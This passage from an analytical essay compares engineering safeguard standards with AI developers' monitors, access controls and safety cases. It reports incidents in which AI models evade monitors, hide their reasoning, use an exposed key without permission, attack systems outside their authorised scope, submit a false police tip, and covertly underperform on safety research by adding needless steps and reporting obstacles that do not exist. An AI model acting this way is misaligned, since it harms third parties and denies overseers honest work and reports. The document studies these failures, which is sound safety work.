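However, as backups of the same age wear, their failure probabilities rise together. If two of the Weibull supports hold one lamp and fail independently, the chance that both fail in their first year is about 1 in 64 million. If both survive to their tenth year, the chance that both fail during that year is about 1 in 900. Replacing them at different times keeps their highest-risk years from coinciding.

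### Whether an inspected safeguard is still single

These cases support relying on a single safeguard only while the conditions behind its failure probability are known to hold. In practice, this means that the conditions held at the last check and that even the fastest credible deterioration could not cause a failure before the next one. Requiring constant confirmation would be too strict, because nobody can measure a jackscrew in flight and every aircraft would be grounded between inspections.

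Under this version, the jackscrew could not be accepted as the only safeguard with 9,550 hours between checks, because poor lubrication was a credible event and could destroy the nut before the next one. The Glória cable would have failed the test on the day workers installed it, whether or not the wrong cable caused the accident. The rule requires good reason to trust a safeguard, so it will sometimes reject one that would have lasted, as it would have rejected the two earlier cables.

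When a safeguard depends on inspection, harm requires both that the part deteriorates and that inspectors miss the damage, so the safeguard might seem to be no longer single. Suppose 1 part in 1,000 develops dangerous damage during its life. Two inspections take place after the damage becomes detectable and before the part breaks, and each finds the damage nine times out of ten. If the inspections are independent, only 1 part in 100,000 breaks in service. But if the workshop signs for both inspections without doing them in 5% of cases, the figure rises to about 1 in 17,000, even though the quality of the steel has not changed.

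Inspection can make a part less likely to break, but it does not help against sudden damage and cannot hold up a load once the part has broken. A code that bans catastrophic single failures should therefore treat an inspected part like any other single part. Because inspection is part of the safeguard, an estimate of how likely the part is to fail should include the chance that the inspection fails too, possibly from the same cause. At Alaska Airlines, one maintenance organisation was responsible for both greasing the part and the check that should have revealed missing grease.

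## How AI developers and standards judge whether a safeguard is adequate

AI developers have very few written limits like the one Alaska Airlines' mechanics had for wear in the jackscrew. The developers' policies call for a "strong argument" or for "sufficiently minimized" risks, and the company that built the safeguard usually decides whether it meets the standard.

### Anthropic's obstacles and arguments

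Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company considered its monitors good enough for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Its policy required safeguards robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse. To judge this, Anthropic asked whether the safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It did not express the requirement as a number because nobody has solid statistics on AI-assisted weapons to base one on.

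Much of the evidence came from a public challenge to defeat earlier versions of the monitors. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight. They averaged about 50 hours each, and none took less than about 33. Anthropic estimates that a weapons project takes weeks or months, so 50 hours is a modest obstacle for anyone with the skill.

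The case for the monitors therefore depends on Anthropic finding and fixing a jailbreak before an attacker gets enough help from it. Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers spread over weeks. Meanwhile, slower and more capable classifiers search past conversations, outside firms watch forums and black markets, and the company pays up to $26,000 for reports of new jailbreaks. It can often fix a weakness within 1 to 10 days. If an attacker needs 28 days of help and the fix takes 10, Anthropic has 18 days to notice the jailbreak.

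This resembles the second route in the medical standard, where a safeguard is allowed to fail if someone notices before harm follows. This approach does not protect against a person who gets everything they need in one afternoon, and Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards are weaker against threats that require only a little guidance. Anthropic also acknowledges that the monitors it deployed may be easier to defeat than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

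The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now calls for arguments instead of obstacles. For biological and chemical weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and expects to meet it, but does not guarantee that it will. It does commit to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones.

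Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment because if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be a good reason to keep developing models, but it doesn't show whether a safeguard works. For example, a monitor that misses 1 in 20 dangerous requests is equally unreliable whether a competitor's monitor misses 1 in 5 or none.

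### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards must also meet this standard during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

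*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Two reviewers could agree that a monitor misses 1% of dangerous requests and still disagree about whether the risk is "sufficiently minimized". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided the overall risk does not increase.

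In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching the critical thresholds. A company whose models are near those thresholds understands the hazard better than when it wrote the rules, but it also has more to gain from lenient ones. OpenAI can revise its framework by itself, whereas an airline needs its regulator's approval to lengthen an inspection interval.

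OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a stricter process. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. Because of a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI no longer relies on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) alone to contain its most capable models. It now trains these models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

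OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and relies more on the model's alignment and system-level controls after release. These layers are not fully independent. OpenAI notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. If training taught a model to hide its intentions, it could weaken both alignment and monitoring at the same time.

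### The few published numbers

The AI company xAI has come closest to accepting a safeguard on a stated failure probability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, singles out xAI and the smaller developer Magic for emphasising quantitative benchmarks. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

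Anthropic has published a similar figure as a research result. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026) gives jailbreak success rates without and with the company's classifiers. If every attempt that beat the classifiers would also have worked without them, the classifiers let through 4.4 ÷ 86, or about 5%, of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

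Both figures can be compared with the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. For safeguards that are needed only occasionally, the levels are:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

A failure probability of 5% falls within SIL 1, the least demanding level. AI companies could adopt the scale, which would at least let outsiders compare their claims. However, safety engineers such as Felix Redmill have criticised it for more than twenty years. Designers qualify software for a level mainly by following prescribed development methods, and nobody has shown that those methods produce the matching failure probability. Manufacturers also tend to advertise a product as "SIL 3", although the level belongs to a safety function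 in a particular use. Both problems would be worse for an AI monitor, which has no settled development methods and faces different requests in every product. The scale also does not account for attackers, who can repeat the 5% of attempts that work.

A company could instead derive a target from the harm it is willing to tolerate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguard, and using a model of the risk to justify the pair. Suppose a company tolerates a 10⁻⁵ chance per year that its model contributes to a catastrophe. It expects 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success if the monitor fails. The monitor's failure probability must then be at most

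10⁻⁵ ÷ (20 × 0.001) = 0.0005.

About 6,000 representative trials without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. But if the chance of success were 1 in 100, the target would be ten times stricter, and nobody knows which estimate is right. Anthropic is therefore right to distrust such a calculation. Its objection does not apply to a limit like xAI's, which requires no estimate of how many people want to build weapons. A fixed limit on a fixed test is a poor measure of total risk, but it lets outsiders see when a safeguard has got worse or when the company has relaxed its standard.

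### Safety cases

Developers who don't state a number increasingly rely on a safety case, which is an argument that one system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes this from a developer's framework, which is a policy for the whole company. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. OpenAI now uses them, and Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include them in their frameworks.

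According to Stelling and colleagues, AI safety cases typically argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. The example company would make the second kind of argument for its network rule. It might claim that the agent cannot reach forbidden machines, argue that every connection passes through one device that enforces the list, and offer evidence that includes a network map and the results of attempted connections. A similar case for Anthropic's tests with the open internet connection would have failed at the first step, because a reviewer who asked for the map could have found another way out.

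Feakins and colleagues found a published AI safety case that presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, a reader cannot tell why passing certain tests should establish such a broad claim. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. To avoid this, engineers start the safety case during design and revise it until the system is retired, so that it can still change what they build.

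### Anthropic's chain of claims

In a pilot assessment published in 2025, Anthropic put the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The IEC lets a medical device manufacturer rely on a single safeguard only if the probability of its failure is negligible. By that standard, the risk Anthropic described would require a second safeguard.

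When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it announced regular Risk Reports that would "quantify risk". Its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, states its main claims about misalignment in words. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, each based on a different kind of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with adversarial training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

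Four weak claims add up to a strong one only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at even, and that each piece of "unlikely" evidence divides them by 4 and each piece of "somewhat unlikely" evidence by 2. With two independent pieces of each kind, the odds fall to 1 to 64 (4 × 4 × 2 × 2), a probability of about 1.5%. If all four reflect the same underlying fact, only the strongest counts, and the probability is 20%. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would produce good results in several of these categories at once.

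The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also argues, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that a model's awareness of being tested undermines the evidence most when the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters most. Anthropic multiplies the probability of misalignment by the expected harm and by the share of that harm its safeguards would fail to prevent. It considers harm from unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz disagrees, because misalignment that has escaped detection has probably escaped the safeguards too. Anthropic concedes that many of its claims would fail together if its models were good at acting covertly.

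Anthropic allowed for errors in its own analysis. According to Mowshowitz, the claims implied a "very low" risk, but the company rated it "low" because it was uncertain. Raising the rating is the right kind of correction for possible errors in an analysis, but the labels don't show how large the correction was.

### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on a Risk Report. The board and an independent trust must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on competitors being just as risky. Outside review is required if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the risk assessment.

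An outside review can expose gaps that insiders missed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agrees with Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that this risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared later. The reviewers would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report. A medical inspector would likewise object to a sound device with an inadequate file, because the file also has to justify the next decision. Public reporting has also revealed lapses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the August report's disclosure of an eleven-month gap.

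Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, so they may be unable to show that their safeguards match the risk. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

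These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's new process. The finding about risk tolerance still matters, because a company without a stated tolerance defines acceptable risk as whatever risk its chosen safeguards leave.

Legislation has begun to give the frameworks some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give companies a reason to make vague commitments, which are harder to violate. In the EU, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and sending their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety and security chapter asks each developer to define when a risk is acceptable, include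 a safety margin for uncertainty, and justify its decision to proceed, but it sets no maximum failure probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet both sets of rules.

In its guidance on evaluating safeguards against misuse, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan for reassessment after release and explain why all of this is enough. Stating the requirements first makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results, but the developer still chooses them.

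Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI now want outside standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, with regulators able to block a release. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed limit on capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, but leave open who would enforce the limit. An outside authority could at least define "adequate", as the FAA does "extremely improbable".

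### AI inside conventional safety functions

Industrial standards bodies consider when a safety function may contain AI. ISO and IEC's 2024 technical report TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the necessary confidence. Nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III.

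The report also classifies systems by how much safety depends on the AI, from AI that makes decisions within the safety function to AI so well separated that it cannot affect safety. A small neural network that estimates a motor's temperature might belong in Class II, because engineers can test it across the whole range of operating conditions. A language model that has to recognise any dangerous request would be hard to place outside Class III.

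One remedy in TR 5469 is to supervise the AI with a simpler function that keeps the system within safe limits. For example, an AI controller could choose the speed of a robot arm while a conventional circuit cuts the power above a fixed speed. The safety claim then depends on the circuit. This approach suits hazards with a measurable limit, such as speed or temperature, but no sensor can measure how dangerous an answer about biology is. The TS 22440 series builds on TR 5469 with requirements, guidance and worked examples.

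### The case for one proven safeguard

Some researchers hope to make the supervising function strong enough to stand alone even for very capable AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, from 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues propose systems that come with a proof of safety. Applied to a gatekeeper that approves or blocks an AI system's actions, their argument has four premises:

1. A mathematical model describes how the actions affect the world.
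2. A specification states which outcomes are unacceptable.
3. A verifier checks a proof that an action satisfies the specification, or keeps the probability of violating it below a stated limit.
4. Every action has to pass the gatekeeper, which blocks any action without a valid proof.

If all four hold, harm is impossible or has a known maximum probability, however clever or hostile the AI is. This would be the first AI safeguard to resemble the 200 kg wire. Rewording a request doesn't help an attacker, because the proof covers every case in the model. The AI can do the hard work of finding the proof, since a small, simple program can check it.

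Because nobody knows the correct model of the world, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) a guardrail that weights many theories by how well they fit the data. It estimates an action's risk using whichever plausible theory predicts the highest probability of harm. Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict harm from an action with probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻³ and 0.5. If a theory needs a weight of at least 5% to be plausible, the guardrail's estimate is 10⁻³. Lowering the cutoff to 1% raises the estimate to 0.5, and the guardrail blocks the action. The choice of cutoff therefore matters as much as the data, and the bound offers no guarantee if the true theory is not among those considered.

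Work on both ideas continues. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for the first, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build an AI system that could serve as the second.

The main objection, which Littlewood and Strigini raised about proofs of ordinary software, is that a proof covers only the modelled world. A company could prove that its firewall settings give an agent no route to the internet, and the proof would still be correct if a contractor had connected the server to a second network. Better theorem-proving software makes such proofs easier to produce but does not check whether the model matches the actual network. Doubt about the model therefore limits how low the overall risk can be, however small the proven bound is.

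Defenders can reply that every safety argument uses a model of the world, and that a formal one at least states its assumptions so that others can inspect them. This is an advantage over a monitor whose weaknesses nobody can list. The advantage is greatest where people can write down the specification, as with network access, machine speeds or drug doses. For a chatbot that answers questions about biology, the second premise fails because nobody can define mathematically which sentences would help someone build a weapon.

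The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, instead favours defence in depth, which combines several layers of imperfect safeguards. This is more realistic for today's general-purpose models, though its benefit depends on how often the layers fail together. A verified gatekeeper could be one of those layers.

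## How AI monitors and access controls lose effectiveness

Several imperfect layers protect an AI system only while each layer stays about as good as it was when tested. Metal parts usually wear slowly, so a mechanic who measures a greased jackscrew today can predict next year's reading fairly well. An AI monitor's failure probability can rise tenfold overnight after an update, even though its code doesn't wear out. It can also rise without any change to the monitor, because it depends on the requests, the model and the people around it.

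### When the requests change

Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of dangerous requests in English and 5% of those in another language. If 1% of dangerous requests are in that language, the overall miss rate is about 0.15%. A year later, the company has customers in a new country and that language's share has grown to 20%, which raises the overall miss rate to 1.1%. The monitor hasn't changed, and a test in English would give 0.1% both times.

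A company may not notice for weeks that a safety classifier has become less accurate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal, because nobody labels live requests as they arrive. Leong therefore tested an alarm that needs no labels. It compares the classifier's most recent suspicion scores with a reference set and goes off when the two distributions differ too much. In 800 runs with four classifiers and five kinds of distribution shift, the alarm detected 86.8% of the shifts. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 requests on average.

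That is quick, but the shift in this test was easy to detect. Most of the shifted requests were harmful and the reference requests were harmless, so the scores changed a lot. If only 1 real request in 10,000 is dangerous, a monitor could start missing all of them and the distribution of scores would hardly change. The alarm also gave 5.4 times as many false alarms on varied traffic like a real product's, unless Leong recalibrated it on such traffic.

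A shift is even harder to detect when the requests stay the same but the right verdict on them changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that decline to decide when they are unsure. Their accuracy on the cases they do decide can be certified, but only for the kind of traffic used in the certification. When the right verdict changed for 2.5% of cases, monitoring with 2,000 probes detected the shift only 11.3% of the time. At 5%, recalibrating with fresh labels restored the classifier's precision to 91% but roughly halved the number of cases it decided. At 10%, the recalibrated classifier declined to decide any cases.

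### When the model changes

When a company replaces the model that a monitor oversees, the requests the monitor should flag can change. A question about growing a pathogen may be harmless if the old model gives a useless answer, but dangerous if the new one answers correctly. The wording of the question is the same, so an alarm based on the requests will not go off.

Some monitors read a model's internal activity instead of its text, and a new version of the model may represent the same sentence differently. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then altered the numbers to imitate a model update. The classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 85% of the time before the change and 50% of the time after it,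 which is no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes came with high confidence, so a company that watched only confidence could have missed the failure.

The experiment used two small models and an artificial disturbance, which Sahoo and colleagues equate with turning each embedding by about 1 degree. The disturbance may have been much larger. If they applied their formula for random drift as printed, noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which would turn an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. A real update might do less damage than the experiment did. Their advice to retrain the classifier with every new version of the model is still sound, because a developer can't know in advance how far an update will move the embeddings.

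An access control can also let more attacks through when a new model attempts them more often. The UK's AI Security Institute gave three OpenAI models simulated cybersecurity tasks and recorded how often each attacked third parties outside its authorised scope. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in a smaller set of runs for GPT-5.5. These tests measured the models, not a safeguard. But if a network rule fails on 1 attempt in 1,000, it would let through 4.6 times as many attacks by Astra as by Sol on the same tasks. Stating the permitted scope more explicitly substantially reduced the behaviour, so the instructions also need revising when the model changes.

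### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts or answers. In July 2025, a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and public institutes called this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). That October, researchers used a language model to grade several leading models' reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same output (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2025). The models did well on both, but the researchers warned that changes in training or architecture could remove this advantage.

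OpenAI and several universities measured a related property with more than 13,000 tasks that ask a model to alter its reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. A high score is a bad sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also leave out what a monitor looks for. In March 2026, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, 13 models from several developers scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Six months later, OpenAI published these scores for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, reported by Financial Express:

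| Model | Reasoning altered as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These are not miss rates, because a model may be able to hide its reasoning without doing so, and a monitor can also watch its actions. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors on sabotage tasks when testers instruct it to. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) adds that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, a change OpenAI says it did not intend. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that by November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

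The decline also makes other safety figures harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, but the flag counts alone don't establish this.

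### Settings, attackers and tired reviewers

Changing one setting can disable a monitor. Some monitors are reasoning models with a limit on how many tokens each reply may use. Leong found that with a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each, because hidden reasoning used up the tokens. The program that collected the scores recorded a default score for each empty reply, so the monitor appeared to be running normally.

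One of the three, OpenAI's o3, needed a limit of about 46 tokens to score half of a set of simple harmless requests, and about 117 to score half of a set of attack prompts. The attack prompts were also longer, which may explain the difference. Either way, if an engineer set the limit at 80 tokens to save money, the monitor would score most of the harmless requests but fail to score most of the attacks.

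A bad setting reaches every copy of a monitor at once, so there may be no early case to warn anyone. In a fleet of aircraft, by contrast, nuts wear at different rates, and the first badly worn one gives the owners a reason to check the others.

Attackers make a monitor less effective by learning how to evade it and sharing what they learn. They can also practise on similar models, so a monitor may lose effectiveness before it handles its first request.

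Human reviewers who check the monitor's alerts can tire. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for each of 40 alerts a day. If false alarms multiply the number of alerts by 5.4, the factor Leong measured, the reviewer has less than two minutes for each. A tired reviewer recovers with rest or a lighter workload. The company can measure the effect of fatigue by adding known dangerous cases to the queue and counting how many the reviewer misses at different times of day.

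### Permissions, credentials and new tools

Access controls mostly lose effectiveness through routine work. For example, an engineer gives an agent access to a database for a one-week project, and nobody withdraws it afterwards. Each grant may have been sensible at the time, but as such grants accumulate, the agent can reach far more than any current task requires. The risk grows with the number of changes rather than the hours in service, so a busy month can add more risk than a quiet year.

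Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, accumulate in the same way. Suppose a company issues 20 keys a month, needs each for one month, and each valid key has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of being compromised. If keys expire after a month, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is about 2.4%. If they never expire, the company has 240 valid keys by the twelfth month, and the chance over the year is about 14%. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that used an exposed key without permission while answering routine questions about a county's earnings figures. An agent that keeps searching for a way to finish its task can find and use a key that the company has forgotten.

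New tools can open routes that an access control was not designed to block. A network rule might limit an agent to ten approved machines, one of which is a mail server. If the company later gives the agent an email account, the rule still enforces that limit, but the agent can now send messages to anyone through the mail server. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents used an internal software repository to exchange messages, which was not its purpose.

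Published audits suggest that faulty configurations are common. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments for about a month and examined them. @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that more than 10% had problems, including scoring loopholes, broken tasks and wrong settings. Only some of these concerned access. A later scan of Anthropic's recent internal evaluations found several wrong settings that models had used, though Anthropic reports that none led to a break-in outside the test environment.

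Such faults can last for months, as the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests did. In the January break-in, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found the connection after trying eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent* (2026).

### Monitors that missed a new kind of behaviour

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was oddly unhelpful with safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days, until the researchers switched to another model. OpenAI described the problem that November in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the affected sessions,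 the company's misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour.

OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of both.

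OpenAI then left out successive groups of sessions, to see which of them accounted for the gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results:

| Sessions left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those with a written decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those with any written ethical doubt | 0.75 |

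A monitor that searched Astra's reasoning for a decision to withhold help would therefore have found the cause of only a small part of the gap. Flagging every ethical doubt would have found the cause of most of it, but reviewers would have had many more alerts to read, often about harmless doubts. Such doubts appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning on OpenAI staff's safety-related requests and 2.9% of the reasoning on their capabilities requests.

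The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. The monitors missed the problem because a new model behaved in a way they were not built to recognise, not because they had deteriorated. People found it because their work was going badly. Testing the monitors more often on familiar misbehaviour would not have helped.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that view. Excessive caution would be a less alarming motive, but the monitors still missed behaviour that was disrupting their own developers' work. OpenAI had recognised this weakness by the time it released the model. In safety documentation from September, quoted by the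 AI news site Transformer, it acknowledged that if Astra underperformed covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### A false tip and a two-month delay

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

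Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did no further damage because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic had no part in that and could not have counted on it.

Anthropic disclosed the tip that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases. Its models had submitted a real government form and accessed public data that normally costs money. Anthropic considers the practical impact minimal but has cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations.

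Astra's underperformance was hard to recognise even for someone who read its reasoning. The tip was visible in a transcript, but nobody noticed it for more than two months. Anthropic could have cut that exposure time to seven days at most by having someone review every transcript weekly, provided the reviewer recognised what the transcript showed.

Continuous monitoring can reveal a failed access control much faster. On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training, and that was meant to work offline, reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

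### The two routes with numbers

To stand alone, a safeguard needs a negligible probability of failure for its whole service life. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of dangerous requests at launch and its miss rate doubles every month as attackers learn and traffic changes. After t months the miss rate is 0.1% × 2ᵗ, which reaches 1% when 2ᵗ = 10, so

t = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 months.

At that pace the monitor would miss everything within ten months. Nobody has measured such a doubling time, and a real monitor might decline faster, more slowly or not at all. Even a perfect result at launch doesn't show how fast the monitor will decline, so it can't justify a claim about the monitor's whole service life.

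An access control has a better chance, provided people rarely change it. Suppose each permission change has a 10⁻⁴ chance of granting access that the agent should not have. After 5,000 changes without a review, the chance of at least one wrong grant is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Under the FAA's limit of 1 in 1,000 for latent failures, the company could make only ten changes between reviews. A machine with no network hardware and no permission settings to change would avoid this problem.

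A company can instead use both safeguards and check them regularly. Suppose the monitor also reads the agent's commands, and harm occurs only if it misses an attempt to reach a forbidden machine that a wrong grant has left open. After 3.3 months and 5,000 changes without checks, the monitor misses about 1% of attempts and the machine has a 39% chance of being open, so both safeguards fail on about 1 attempt in 250. If the company restores the monitor's miss rate to 0.1% every month and removes all wrong grants after every 100 changes, these probabilities never exceed 0.2% and 1%. Both safeguards then fail on at most about 1 attempt in 50,000, roughly 200 times less often than without checks.

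This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, but a single software release might change both the monitor and the permissions. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a release has disabled both, that possibility contributes 50 times as much risk as everything else. The company should therefore avoid changing both safeguards in one release, and should confirm that one still works before changing the other.

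### When to test again

The doubling example also gives a way to set the interval between tests. Let L be the highest miss rate the company will accept, U the upper bound from its latest test, and D the shortest credible time in which the miss rate could double. The miss rate should stay below L for

T = D × log₂(L/U).

By the rule of three, U ≈ 3/n after n representative prompts without a miss. For L = 1% and D = one month, the intervals are:

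| Prompts without a miss | Upper bound U | Time until the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | None |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.7 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.3 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6.6 months |

Making the test ten times larger adds only 3.3 months. If the miss rate can double in two weeks, every interval is halved. Knowing how fast a monitor can decline is therefore more useful than extending an already large test at launch. When the interval ends, the company may no longer rely on the claim unless someone has retested the monitor.

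An expiry date limits the damage from gradual decline, but a faulty update can do harm for months before that date arrives. Some events should therefore trigger requalification at once:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
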